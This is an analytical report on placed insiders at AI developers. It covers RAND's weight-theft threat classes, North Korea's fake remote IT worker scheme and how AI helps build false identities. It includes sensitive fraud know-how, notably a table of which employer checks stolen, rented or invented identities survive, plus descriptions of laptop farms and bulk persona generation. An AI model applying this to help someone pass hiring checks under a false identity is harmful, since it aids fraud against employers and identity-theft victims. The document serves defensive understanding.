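# AI-fabricated identities, deepfakes and hostile insiders in technology companies

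## What a placed insider is, and why placing one used to be expensive

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will use that access against it. Many insiders who cause harm are ordinary employees who make a mistake, or who turn on their employer after years of honest work. A placed insider joins the organisation already working for a hostile party. Intelligence services have long placed agents this way. More recently, North Korea has got remote IT workers into foreign companies under false identities. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound and video on request) now helps such applicants write applications, get through video interviews and do the work afterwards.

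This raises the question of whether a group other than an intelligence service, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist organisation, can now get its own person hired at a company that builds the most advanced AI systems. The answer depends on how much AI has changed the process, so it helps to know first what placing someone used to involve and what it cost.

### Four ways in

Insider-level access is the access to systems, documents and colleagues that an employee or contractor has by virtue of the job. An attacker can come by it in four ways, which people often run together. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, catalogued 38 methods of stealing an AI model in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and its catalogue includes a real case for each of the four:

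- A group can place its own person, who applies for the job, wins it and starts work with a prior loyalty. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who rose high in British intelligence, is the famous example.
- It can recruit somebody who already works there, through money, threats or an appeal to belief. In 2023 US authorities arrested two Navy sailors on charges of passing military information to China for bribes.
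- It can use impersonation, which means posing as a particular person whom the target already trusts, such as a company's finance chief. A looser version is to pose as anyone with a reason to be in the building, as attackers did when they played overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and fitted its computers with devices that record keystrokes.
- It can steal a login. A China-based group entered the US government's personnel agency with a credential it had stolen from a subcontractor, in a breach that affected tens of millions of background-check records.

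The differences matter because each route faces different defences. A company can cancel a stolen login as soon as it notices the theft. An impersonator has only as long as the phone call or night shift lasts. A recruited employee may have been honest when hired, in which case more careful hiring would not have helped. The placed insider is the one who has to get past the hiring process, and afterwards has a genuine account and badge, and a manager who expects them at work.

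A placed insider also doesn't need a false name. A fabricated identity is one way to get hired. It is a false persona that usually combines a real person's details with an invented history and an altered photograph. Philby used his own name, so a perfect identity check would have confirmed his identity.

### What there is to steal

An AI developer has two assets that would justify the effort of placing an insider. The better known is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND concentrated on weights because producing them takes expensive computing power, data and research. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid all these costs, and RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand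 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer could no longer monitor or restrict what anyone did with the stolen copy.

The other asset is algorithmic insights, the unpublished methods and know-how that developers use to build models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 RAND report, uses the term for everything from a model's architecture to tricks for cleaning data or running a finished model cheaply. Such methods have been worth a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

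Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model its new owner trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns from their preferences. Someone who stole the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but would have gained an advantage that compounded with each new generation of models.

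A weak group could use stolen weights more easily than a stolen insight, since running a model takes far fewer resources than building one. But weights are harder to steal, because those of a leading model fill terabytes and the developer may notice that much data being moved. An insight may fit into a few sentences, which an employee can memorize. To exploit it, though, a group needs its own computing power, data and engineers. A criminal gang is unlikely to have these, so it would have to find a buyer who does.

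### Candidate placement

In what RAND calls candidate placement, an attacker employs and trains people before they join the target organisation and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive roles there. RAND describes this as "much more costly (and less opportunistic)" than the other ways of using people, but says it can be much more effective at securing reliable and extensive access once it succeeds.

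The comparison with bribery explains both parts of that judgement. Bribery is opportunistic because the briber starts with someone who already has access and looks for a weakness, such as debts, a grudge or a conviction. It also carries less risk than most people imagine, because the briber can pretend to be somebody else. In an example from RAND, an adversary approaches an employee who believes AI progress should be slower and presents a scheme that supposedly slows it. If the employee refuses and reports the approach, the trail leads to a false identity. But what the briber gets depends on who is corruptible and what that person can reach. A group that places its own person can choose the role it wants and doesn't have to wonder whether the recruit will have second thoughts about betraying the company, though agents do sometimes change sides.

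In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also described candidate placement as costly but highly effective. They cite the earlier report for this, so it isn't independent evidence. RAND had experts rate how feasible placement was for different kinds of attacker, but it did not put a number on the cost. It did give three historical examples.

Philby's case is the clearest. The catalogue entry for the National Archives' *KV 2/4737*, a British file from 1963, records that the Soviet intelligence officer Arnold Deutsch recruited him in 1934, after Philby had become a committed communist at Cambridge. He joined the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) in 1940, after Guy Burgess, another Soviet agent already working there, suggested him to a colleague. (RAND describes him as an executive of MI5, the domestic service, but MI5 was the agency that investigated him.) Philby rose to a senior position and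 served in Washington from 1949 to 1951. He came under suspicion only when Burgess and a fellow agent, Donald Maclean, defected, and proof did not emerge until 1962, as the National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* recounts. The following January, an MI6 officer confronted him in Beirut and obtained a partial confession, but Philby escaped to the Soviet Union.

Marcus Klingberg's case is harder to classify. Klingberg, a Polish-born epidemiologist who had served in the Red Army, emigrated to Israel in 1948. In 1957 he became deputy scientific director of the Israel Institute for Biological Research, which handled the country's chemical and biological weapons work, and he passed information about that work to the Soviet Union. Some Israeli security officers believed that Soviet intelligence had prompted his emigration, which he always denied. According to his indictment, he began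 spying in 1957, the year he joined the institute, but his memoirs give the date as 1950. If the memoirs are right, he was already a Soviet source when he took the post, and he counts as a placed insider. If the indictment is right, he may have started spying only after he joined. Either way, he earned his scientific standing through his own career, and there is no sign that the Soviets had groomed him for the position.

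RAND's third example, Hanjuan Jin, doesn't fit at all. She was a software engineer who joined Motorola in 1998. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Suburban Chicago Woman Sentenced to Four Years in Prison* (2012) reports that she took medical leave in 2006 and, while on leave, secretly sought work with Sun Kaisens, a Chinese company that developed telecommunications technology for the Chinese military. Customs officers stopped her at a Chicago airport in February 2007 with a one-way ticket to China and more than 1,000 Motorola documents. A judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets and acquitted her of economic espionage. In *United States v. Jin*, Posner (2013) upheld the conviction for the appeals court and explained that the trial judge believed she was guilty of espionage as well, but did not think the prosecution had proved it beyond a reasonable doubt. Neither account suggests that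 anybody sent her to Motorola. She looks like an employee who changed sides about eight years into the job. Her case does illustrate the point about insights, since Posner remarked that in China she would have been "a walking repository of knowledge" about Motorola's system.

The published record of candidate placement contains only one clear case, one arguable case, and one that belongs in a different category. This doesn't show that placements are rare, because a successful one leaves no record and RAND warns that known attacks are only a subset of those that take place. But with so few cases, the claim that placing an insider used to be expensive rests mostly on expert judgement, and the 32 experts RAND interviewed held widely varying views on attacks that work through people. The claim is still reasonable, because it is fairly easy to see where the money and effort would go.

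### What made it expensive

The sponsor has to pay for preparation before knowing whether the employer will hire the candidate. Soviet intelligence recruited Philby six years before he joined MI6. The skills needed for a research post at an AI developer take about as long to acquire, so a group has to find a specialist who already sympathises with it or support somebody through years of study and early jobs. The candidate may then lose the post to a better applicant.

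The agent also needs a cover that will convince colleagues every day for the whole length of the employment, not just an interviewer for an hour. It helped Philby and Klingberg that most of their cover was true. They were as able as they appeared, and had only one thing to hide. Even so, a cover can fail through no fault of the agent. Burgess and Maclean exposed Philby by running away. Klingberg passed a polygraph test in 1965 and surveillance of him turned up nothing, but in 1982 the KGB told another of its agents to renew contact with him, and that agent was secretly working for the Israelis. Staying in touch with a placed insider takes effort, and each contact is a chance for somebody to notice.

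An agent who works in the target's offices can also be arrested by the target's police. Israel arrested Klingberg in 1983, and a court sentenced him in secret to 20 years in prison, the first ten of which he spent in solitary confinement. Few people will accept that risk, and those who do generally want a great deal of money or believe deeply in the cause. The sponsor runs a risk too, because a captured agent can talk. Similarly, RAND says of armed break-ins that people who need a lot of training and resources are often easier to connect to whoever sent them.

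A state can spread these costs over many placements, but a smaller group cannot. Employers in the same field tend to select on similar criteria, so a service that has prepared an agent for one company needs to make only limited adjustments for another. RAND notes that a service working at scale can draw on people it trained long before it chose the target. Each additional placement may therefore cost such a service quite little. A gang that wants one theft from one company has no such pool and has to pay the full cost of a single attempt that may fail.

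### How RAND ranks attackers and defences

To compare attackers of such different sizes, RAND sorts operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attackers of that class.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
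| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
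| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The figures are rough equivalents. Besides money, OC4 and OC5 operations have state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserves the OC5 category for the handful of operations those states care about most. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 defences were not yet achievable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five attacker classes for algorithmic insights, with a parallel set of security levels that adds further measures to those that protect weights.

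RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. A lone employee has nothing like a million dollars or a team of ten, but does have access, possibly that of a senior researcher. Because insiders are in OC3, SL3 is the lowest level designed with them in mind. The threat model for SL2 leaves them out, and RAND says they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

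A weak group, such as one competent hacker with $10,000, is an OC2 attacker, and a company at SL2 should usually be able to keep it out. If that group gets somebody onto the payroll, the company faces an OC3 threat, which its defences were not designed to handle, even though the group doesn't have a million dollars. When placing an insider took years of preparation and an agent willing to risk prison, few groups that small could do it, and a company could reasonably wait to worry about placed insiders until it had begun to worry about foreign intelligence services.

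## How North Korea's remote worker scheme operates

North Korea has been getting its people hired by foreign companies since about 2014, and it avoids most of the difficulties Soviet intelligence faced. Its workers take remote IT jobs under fabricated identities and do them from China, Russia or North Korea itself, where the employer's police can't arrest them. They don't need any particular post, so a worker rejected by one company applies to another. The scheme grew after 2020, when the pandemic made it normal for companies to hire people they had never met in person.

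The most detailed public account is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), where DPRK is the abbreviation of North Korea's official name. It comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, that tries to fill the gap left when the UN's panel of experts on North Korea disbanded. Much of the report relies on information from unnamed member governments, which outsiders can't check. American court cases cover fewer people in more detail and describe largely the same methods.

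### From training to payday

Most of the workers belong to teams that answer to a state body, often one involved in weapons production, such as the Munitions Industry Department. These bodies send teams abroad under the names of front companies. One such company housed 15 people in the dormitory of a clothing factory near the Chinese border city of Dandong, where they built gambling websites in groups of four. A team in Laos rotated its members, and experienced workers taught newcomers technical skills and English before leaving. According to the monitoring team, each group has a manager who supplies identity documents and payment accounts and makes sure every worker meets a quota of at least $10,000 a month. The Ministry of State Security watches over some teams to deter defections.

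The worker then needs a false identity. Some of the Dandong group took images of Chinese identity cards from the internet, added their own portraits, and copied the careers of the cards' real owners from LinkedIn. The team in Laos used the details of Ukrainians, supplied by local helpers. Workers also buy or rent freelance-site accounts that have already passed an identity check. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) reports that workers pay people for the use of professional networking accounts with years of genuine history. Heiner, an analyst with the Security Alliance, describes workers who now spend their time recruiting collaborators abroad, some of whom don't know whom they are helping.

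The workers apply for jobs in bulk, both directly to employers and through recruiters and freelance sites. In late 2024 one worker was running at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States, and used some of them as references for others. Workers add finished freelance work to their CVs, which helps them win the next job. A worker who is hired can then bring in colleagues. In 2022 one member of the Laos team became a senior leader at an American start-up and commissioned work worth up to $250,000, some of it from other North Koreans.

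The workers prepare for interviews much as other applicants do. Files on an exposed account that investigators link to North Korean hackers included CVs for invented people, self-introduction scripts and model answers to common questions. Some workers hire someone else to take the interview for them.

After hiring a remote worker, an employer usually posts a laptop to the worker's home, and a request to send it to China would raise suspicion. The worker therefore needs a facilitator, a person in the employer's country who lends an address, an identity or a bank account. A home or office where a facilitator keeps these laptops running is called a laptop farm. Matthew Knoot ran one in Nashville, where companies sent laptops addressed to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the group had stolen. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent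 Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, Knoot installed remote-access software on the laptops so that a North Korean in China appeared to be working from Nashville.

Besides hosting laptops, facilitators now appear on camera, attend meetings, and even take urine tests or submit fingerprints on a worker's behalf, according to the FBI. The workers look for people in financial trouble to recruit as facilitators, and usually give them a cover story, such as being a Ukrainian refugee or a Chinese professional who needs a temporary American address.

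The salary goes to an account in the stolen name or to a shell company. In Knoot's case, somebody reported most or all of the earnings to the tax authorities as Andrew M.'s income. The money then moves through payment services, cryptocurrency and brokers, many of them in China. Western payment platforms have closed so many of these accounts that workers are turning to cryptocurrency. In October 2026, the US Treasury accused two Russians of each handling about $3.5 million for one North Korean company (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*).

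Workers keep very little of what they earn. The FBI estimates that the state receives 85–90% of the revenue. The monitoring team says that workers may keep as little as 5–10% of their gross income, and that some have to use their own money to cover what they owe partners and superiors.

### The court cases

Nearly everyone the United States has imprisoned over the scheme is a facilitator, because facilitators are the ones it can reach. In the largest case, Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, ran a laptop farm that served workers at more than 300 US companies.

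| Facilitators | Period | Companies affected | Earned by the workers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | About three years | Over 300 | Over $17 million | 8.5 years in prison (2025) |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021–2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 9 years, and 7 years 8 months (April 2026) |
| Erick Prince and others | 2020–2024 | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | 18 months for Prince (May 2026) |
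| Matthew Knoot | 2022–2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | 18 months (May 2026) |
| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena | 2019–2026 | About 70 | Over $3 million | Charged (October 2026) |

The case against the Wangs, two New Jersey residents, best shows how the scheme is organised. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes Kejia Wang as the group's US manager. He travelled to China twice in 2023 to meet his partners, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. He supervised at least five other facilitators, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. The group used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans. The Wangs' shell companies, which had no staff or business of their own, received millions of dollars from the employers.

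Facilitators cost the scheme little compared with what the workers earn. In the Wang case, six of them shared nearly $700,000, about 14% of what the workers brought in. Prince received $89,000 for hosting laptops and using his own company to supply "certified" workers to employers. Knoot received $15,100, about 6% of his workers' wages, and went to prison. The victim companies in Knoot's case spent over $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, about twice what they had paid in wages.

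The figures also suggest that most of the jobs didn't last. In every case in the table, earnings averaged between $15,000 and $63,000 per company. A full-time American software developer earns more than $100,000 a year, so a typical placement must have been short, part-time or a small contract. There are exceptions, such as a team that freelanced for one American software company for eight years. A scheme like this makes its money by holding many jobs at once, so it can survive losing any one of them.

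The scheme can also survive the loss of facilitators. In June 2025 the FBI searched 21 known or suspected laptop farms in 14 states and seized more than 130 laptops, according to the trade publication HR Dive. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 agents went to more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices. That is fewer than five devices per home, which fits the FBI's observation that workers now use more farms with fewer laptops at each, so that a single raid does less damage. Researchers quoted in iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* expected the disruption to be short-lived. The eight other people indicted alongside Zhenxing Wang, all Chinese or Taiwanese nationals, were still at large when he went to prison.

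### How big the scheme is

In March 2024 the UN panel estimated that the scheme earned $250 million to $600 million a year, from about 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea, according to Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year*. The monitoring team estimated $350 million to $800 million for 2024. Although this range is higher than the panel's, the team called the year's income "a modest decrease" on 2023.

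The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the team's own headcounts. The team estimated that in early 2025 there were 1,000 to 2,000 workers abroad and 450 to 1,200 in North Korea. Workers abroad earned about $10,000 a month on average, and those at home may have earned about the same. At that rate, the whole workforce would earn between $174 million and $384 million a year. To bring in $800 million, even the largest workforce in the estimate would have to average $250,000 each a year. Some individuals do earn that much, but it is more likely that the true income is near the bottom of the range or that there are more workers than the team estimated. The team describes its headcounts as conservative, and a 2023 UN estimate allowed for as many as 10,000 workers abroad.

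CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, reported that such intrusions into companies had risen by 220% in a year, which Fortune quotes as a sign that the scheme has proliferated. CrowdStrike counts only the cases it detects, so the figure would also rise if it got better at spotting these workers or if more companies asked it to look. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection against them. The figure is good evidence that companies are finding many more cases than before, but it doesn't show that the number of workers has tripled.

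There is better evidence that the scheme has spread geographically. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, saw workers turn increasingly to Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom during 2024. In October 2026 South Korean police disclosed their first case, in which a private company hired a suspected North Korean under a false identity in 2025 and had them do development work (Park, 2026, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*).

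The remote worker scheme brings in far less than North Korea's hackers steal. The US State Department put their cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group, though North Korea denied involvement. *North Korea's best exploit is your org chart* (Kim, 2026) discusses that theft together with the remote workers, but the theft involved a fake job interview, not a hired worker. In a long-running campaign of this kind, North Korean hackers pose as the employer and trick applicants into installing malicious software. People easily confuse this with the worker scheme because both involve a job interview, but even perfect checks on new hires would leave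 a company exposed to it.

### What was in place before generative AI

Every stage of the scheme was running before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought generative AI to a mass audience. The eight-year freelance contract began in about 2016. Prosecutors say Bostelle and Pena hosted laptops from 2019, and Prince was placing workers by June 2020. In May 2022 three US government departments warned that an individual worker could earn up to $300,000 a year and that the workers together brought in hundreds of millions of dollars. Estimates for 2024 are of the same order.

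Generative AI did not make the scheme possible, and there is no obvious jump in income since it arrived. But AI may still have helped, because employers and police have become much better at catching these workers over the same years, and without it the income might have fallen further. North Korea clearly thinks the technology is worth having. Greig reports that, according to the US Treasury, a North Korean company that managed millions of dollars of workers' earnings also helped them use AI to get hired at American firms.

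AI can take over the desk work of inventing a persona, writing applications, preparing for interviews and doing the job, but even here it competes with cheap human labour. The FBI reports that the workers pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to apply by hand to as many openings as possible, to sit interviews, and sometimes to do the entire job for a fraction of the salary. The workers were still hiring these people in October 2026, when AI could write an application in seconds and did much of the world's programming. The FBI says paid helpers let the workers avoid detection and hold more jobs at once. Another reason may be that a real person on camera gets past checks that a fake one doesn't.

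Other parts of the scheme need people no matter what the software can do. Someone has to receive the laptop at home and keep it running, and someone has to open the bank accounts, turn cryptocurrency into cash and risk prison. The North Korean state also selects and trains the workers, sends them abroad and can stop them from taking the money for themselves.

### What the workers want

An employer who discovers a North Korean on the payroll will want to know whether the worker was a spy or a programmer sending a salary home. The evidence is considerably better for some possible motives than for others.

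Wages are by far the best-documented aim of the scheme. They appear in every case in the table, and the quotas and managers exist to collect them. According to Mandiant's contribution to the monitoring team's report, until late 2024 workers who lost a job sometimes tried to return to the same company under another of their personas, for which they offered references. A worker who wanted only to steal secrets would have had little reason to reapply.

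The FBI says that workers also "almost always exfiltrate data" because most of them have to record their screens so that their daily work can be tracked. The recordings are kept on the worker's own machine, outside the employer's control. Even a worker with no interest in secrets therefore builds up an archive of whatever appeared on the screen, which the North Korean state could later ask for.

Deliberate theft is less common in the public record, though some of it is serious. Between January and April 2024, an overseas conspirator in the Wang case accessed the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and took export-controlled technical data. The case involved more than 100 companies, but this is the only theft the Justice Department describes in any detail. The Dandong group copied and sold customers' personal details from the gambling sites it worked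 on. China, which hosts more of these workers than any other country, reportedly arrested one in March 2025 for stealing information about its own military technology.

Extortion has become more common since about October 2024, when Mandiant began to see more dismissed workers threaten to publish a former employer's data or give it to a competitor. It also saw them target larger organisations. Mandiant suggests that these workers may have realised the company had discovered their identity and would not rehire them. In January 2025 the FBI warned that workers were holding stolen code hostage and had in some cases published it when the victim refused to pay, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns*.

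News Wire's *North Korean worker used fake ID to get remote IT job* (2026) describes a New Zealand case that closely follows this pattern, drawing on a September 2026 report by the country's National Cyber Security Centre. A large business became suspicious of a remote contractor's identity details and contacted the authorities, who found that the contractor was North Korean. A New Zealand citizen had been receiving and operating the company's laptop for the contractor. The company immediately ended the contract and refused to pay for the work. The contractor threatened to leak commercially sensitive information only after this, so the threat looks like a wage earner's attempt to get something out of a lost job.

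Some of the threats are now physical. The FBI says workers have threatened violence to get paid, and Greig quotes its warning that they have sent hired Americans to victim companies and to the homes of laptop farm operators to intimidate them. These accounts show that extortion has increased, but neither the FBI nor Mandiant gives a number of victims in them, so the share of dismissed workers who try it is unclear.

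A few workers have stolen cryptocurrency directly. The monitoring team names four thefts in 2024, and in June 2025 US prosecutors charged four North Koreans with taking over $900,000 from two companies. In the biggest of the 2024 thefts, workers who had joined the developers of Munchables, an online game, altered its code and took $62.5 million. They had no proper plan for laundering the money, and found that the quick ways of moving it out accepted only tiny amounts at a time, while the official route took 14 days. They cashed out about $6,000 and returned the rest the next day.

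The most worrying possibility for a technology company is that a worker hands their access to the state's professional hackers. The public evidence for this is mostly general. Lockheed Martin's notice to suppliers, *Beware of Imposters*, says that the workers normally do IT work unrelated to hacking but have used their access to enable North Korean intrusions. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes how a worker might let a contact into the network to install malicious software, mainly to steal cryptocurrency and passwords. The monitoring team also reports signs of a link between the workers and the hackers. An animation studio in China that employed North Korean workers was in touch with known hackers and shared many facilitators with them, and one worker in Russia may have taken part in the fake-interview campaign.

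The significance of these links is disputed. *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, argues that the monitoring team blurs the distinction between wage earners and hackers by treating both as parts of one cyber programme. It says the team never settles whether the workers' main mission is to earn money or whether they increasingly combine this with opportunistic crime, and it takes the Munchables theft as evidence that the workers lack the skills of the state's hacking units. It also criticises the team's report for mentioning collaboration between the two groups without explaining whether it is routine or occasional.

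This criticism seems fair and fits the record. Most of these workers are probably there to bring in income, as their managers intend, and turn to theft or blackmail when they see an opportunity or lose the job. But the distinction may not last throughout a worker's employment, because the hackers and many of the workers answer to the same government, which can change a worker's instructions at any time. There are also hints that the government wants workers in more sensitive jobs. In 2024, Mandiant found a suspected worker applying for a job that required a US security clearance, and by October 2026 the FBI was warning that workers were seeking identities that would let them apply for such jobs. The motive could still be wages, since cleared jobs tend to pay well, but a worker who got one would have access that North Korea's intelligence services want.

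## Fabricated identities and simulated competence

To keep a job under a false name, a worker has to convince the employer that they are who they claim to be and that they can do the work. A fabricated identity helps with the first. Until recently the second took real skill, but a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can now supply much of that skill. Good evidence shows that AI helps with false identities, though less than one might expect. Its contribution to skill could matter much more, but the evidence for that is weaker.

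### Stolen, rented and invented identities

A fraudulent job applicant may use a real person's name without their knowledge, borrow one with its owner's consent, or invent one. KnowBe4, an American company that trains office staff to recognise online fraud, reports that North Korean workers use all three kinds of identity. Some kinds withstand an employer's checks much better than others.

An applicant who uses a real American's stolen identity can largely pass a background check. According to Nisos, a firm that investigates this kind of fraud, the check confirms that the name matches a Social Security number, that the university awarded the degree and that the past employer exists. All of this can be true of the victim. But the applicant doesn't have the victim's face or live at the victim's address, and so has to alter the photograph on the victim's documents and find a reason to have the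 work laptop sent somewhere else.

A rented identity is stronger because its owner can help, by showing their face to an identity-checking service or collecting a parcel with a genuine driving licence. But the owner wants money, and the police can find and question them.

An invented identity is easy to create and has no victim who might notice, but no official records support it. In *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere!*, Grimes says KnowBe4 knew its background checks would catch one. Someone using an invented identity can still find work where nobody checks official records, such as on some freelance sites.

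The table shows how each kind of identity should fare if the employer does the check properly.

| Check | Stolen | Rented | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of official records | Usually survives | Survives | Fails |
| Emailed copy of an identity document | Survives if the altered photograph is convincing | Survives | Survives if the forgery is convincing |
| Asking a past employer whether someone of that name worked there | Survives if the CV follows the victim's real career | Survives if the CV follows the owner's real career | Fails, unless the referee is false too |
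| Comparing the applicant's live face with a photograph the government holds | Fails | Survives only if the owner appears | Fails |
| Handing over the laptop in person against photo ID | Needs a stand-in with a forged card | Survives if the owner collects it | Needs a stand-in with a forged card |

Some workers borrow only part of a real person's identity. *The North Korean on your payroll*, published in February 2026 by Okta, which sells login and identity software, describes a worker it calls JJ, who interviewed for jobs over two years and dropped several personas in that time. JJ used to tell recruiters that he had no LinkedIn profile. In September 2025 he began giving them one with almost 200 connections and endorsements from what looked like real colleagues. The profile belonged to a real person who had recently left the company listed on it, and JJ had changed his persona's name to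 match. A recruiter who called that company to check would have been told that someone of that name had worked there.

### How a false applicant got through at KnowBe4

In July 2024 KnowBe4 discovered that its new principal software engineer, hired for an internal AI team, was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. Its chief executive described the case within days in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024), and Grimes later added more detail. Companies rarely publish this much about their own mistakes. The two accounts describe each check that the applicant, who called himself Kyle, went through.

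The applicant supplied a photograph that he or a helper had made by using AI to put his face onto a stock picture of somebody else in glasses and formal clothes. Because the face was his own, he matched the photograph when KnowBe4's staff checked it on video. The comparison could not show whether he was the American whose name he used. For that, the company would have needed a photograph of the American from another source.

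He did four video interviews with various employees. KnowBe4 had written about the North Korean scheme the previous October and thought these workers avoided cameras. Grimes says the company did not expect one who would gladly appear on screen. Neither account suggests that he replaced his face during the calls or mentions AI helping him answer questions.

The background check came back clear because the stolen identity was valid. KnowBe4 was then looking mainly for criminal records and other traditional warning signs. A more careful check might have exposed the disguise. Sjouwerman concedes that the names in the check were inconsistent and that the company may not have vetted the references properly, and he advises others not to rely on email references alone. KnowBe4 then sent the applicant's laptop to an address that appeared nowhere in his application, after he gave a plausible excuse.

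He switched the laptop on at 9:55 pm on 15 July and tried to install software that steals passwords, first from a USB device and then from a server on the local network. The laptop's security software blocked these attempts and alerted KnowBe4's security team. An analyst assumed that the new colleague needed help and messaged him. He replied that he had been fixing a problem with his router, made an excuse when the analyst suggested a voice call, and eventually stopped answering. By about 10:20 pm the team had cut the laptop off from the company's network.

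As a new employee, he could access only email, chat, video calls and a training system. In an FAQ about the incident, KnowBe4 (2024) could only guess at what he wanted. It suggested that he may have hoped to find passwords left by a previous user, although the machine was new.

Every check before the first day failed, and the company caught him only because he did something reckless within minutes of getting the laptop. A worker who had just started on the job would not have set off that alarm. AI played a small part. Its only use in either account is the photograph, which someone could also have made with ordinary editing software. KnowBe4 sells security training and gains from the publicity, but the story embarrasses the company enough to be credible. KnowBe4 now sends laptops for new American staff to a nearby UPS shop, where they must show photo ID to collect them. A remote worker can't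 do that without a helper, though Grimes notes that these workers also use fake IDs in person when they need to.

### Building personas in bulk

The KnowBe4 applicant needed one good persona, but most workers apply for many jobs and need several. AI saves them the most effort in producing these multiple personas.

Microsoft uses the name Jasper Sleet for North Korea's remote worker programme. In October 2024 its analysts found an exposed online repository of the workers' files, containing CVs, email accounts, guides to identity theft, payment records, and original and AI-enhanced photographs of suspected workers. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, from June 2025, concludes that the workers steal an identity and use a face-swapping program to put their own face on the documents. It also says their CVs had become more polished, with fewer grammatical errors.

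By March 2026 the workers were using chatbots for most of the writing as well. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that they use AI to suggest names that suit a persona's supposed nationality, identify the skills a job advertisement requires and rewrite the persona to fit. They also use it to produce cover letters and portfolios. The workers can be careless. Microsoft found the same AI-made portrait, with slight variations, on the CVs of supposedly different people.

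Some of the heaviest users are the workers' facilitators. Okta tracked the online services that known facilitators signed in to during early 2025. These services included tools for handling many phone and email accounts at once, filling in application forms, scoring CVs against the software employers use to sort them, and rehearsing interviews. Okta thinks these tools let a small group of facilitators manage dozens of candidates, each with several personas. But it could not see past the login pages, so it inferred the uses from what each service offers. Some of its suggestions are quite speculative, such as that facilitators advertise fake jobs to study real candidates' applications.

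The applications come in large numbers. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (September 2025) tracked more than 130 identities. Okta's later study says they had over 6,500 interviews with 500 companies, but *Okta warns of North Korean fraud in remote tech hiring* (Salivio, 2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 5,000. The higher figure is more plausible because 500 companies would have held an average of 13 interviews each with these applicants, whereas Okta says the vast majority never get a second interview. Okta's 2025 study also refers to thousands of companies. On either count, each identity averaged about 50 interviews.

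In February 2026, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects for developers, published the most detailed evidence of the mass production of fake identities. (Biometric Update's *GitHub reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses* credits the analysis to GitHub, a competitor.) GitLab had come across the private projects of a small North Korean team that was creating these identities. The team collected photographs from social media and AI image generators, blended faces to make new ones, put these on fake passports from an illegal document service, and automatically opened email and professional networking accounts. The personas most often claimed to be from Serbia, and the rest claimed to be from elsewhere in Eastern Europe or from Southeast Asia.

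GitLab could count the personas because the team uploaded a copy of its database by mistake. In September 2024 the database held 135 identities and more than 73,000 potential contacts. The team had only just started and worked much harder on the system over the next three months, so the eventual number may be much higher. Just over 40% of its attempts to get an identity verified succeeded, but the failures hardly mattered because the team could create more identities.

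GitLab also found that the team had used a copying tool on at least 48 code repositories, many of them presumably belonging to clients. The tool let members submit work under the right false name and, as a side effect, left the team with a copy of everything they used it on. The claim that the personas gained access to at least 48 private codebases is based on this count, which doesn't measure how many of the 135 personas found work or how valuable the code was.

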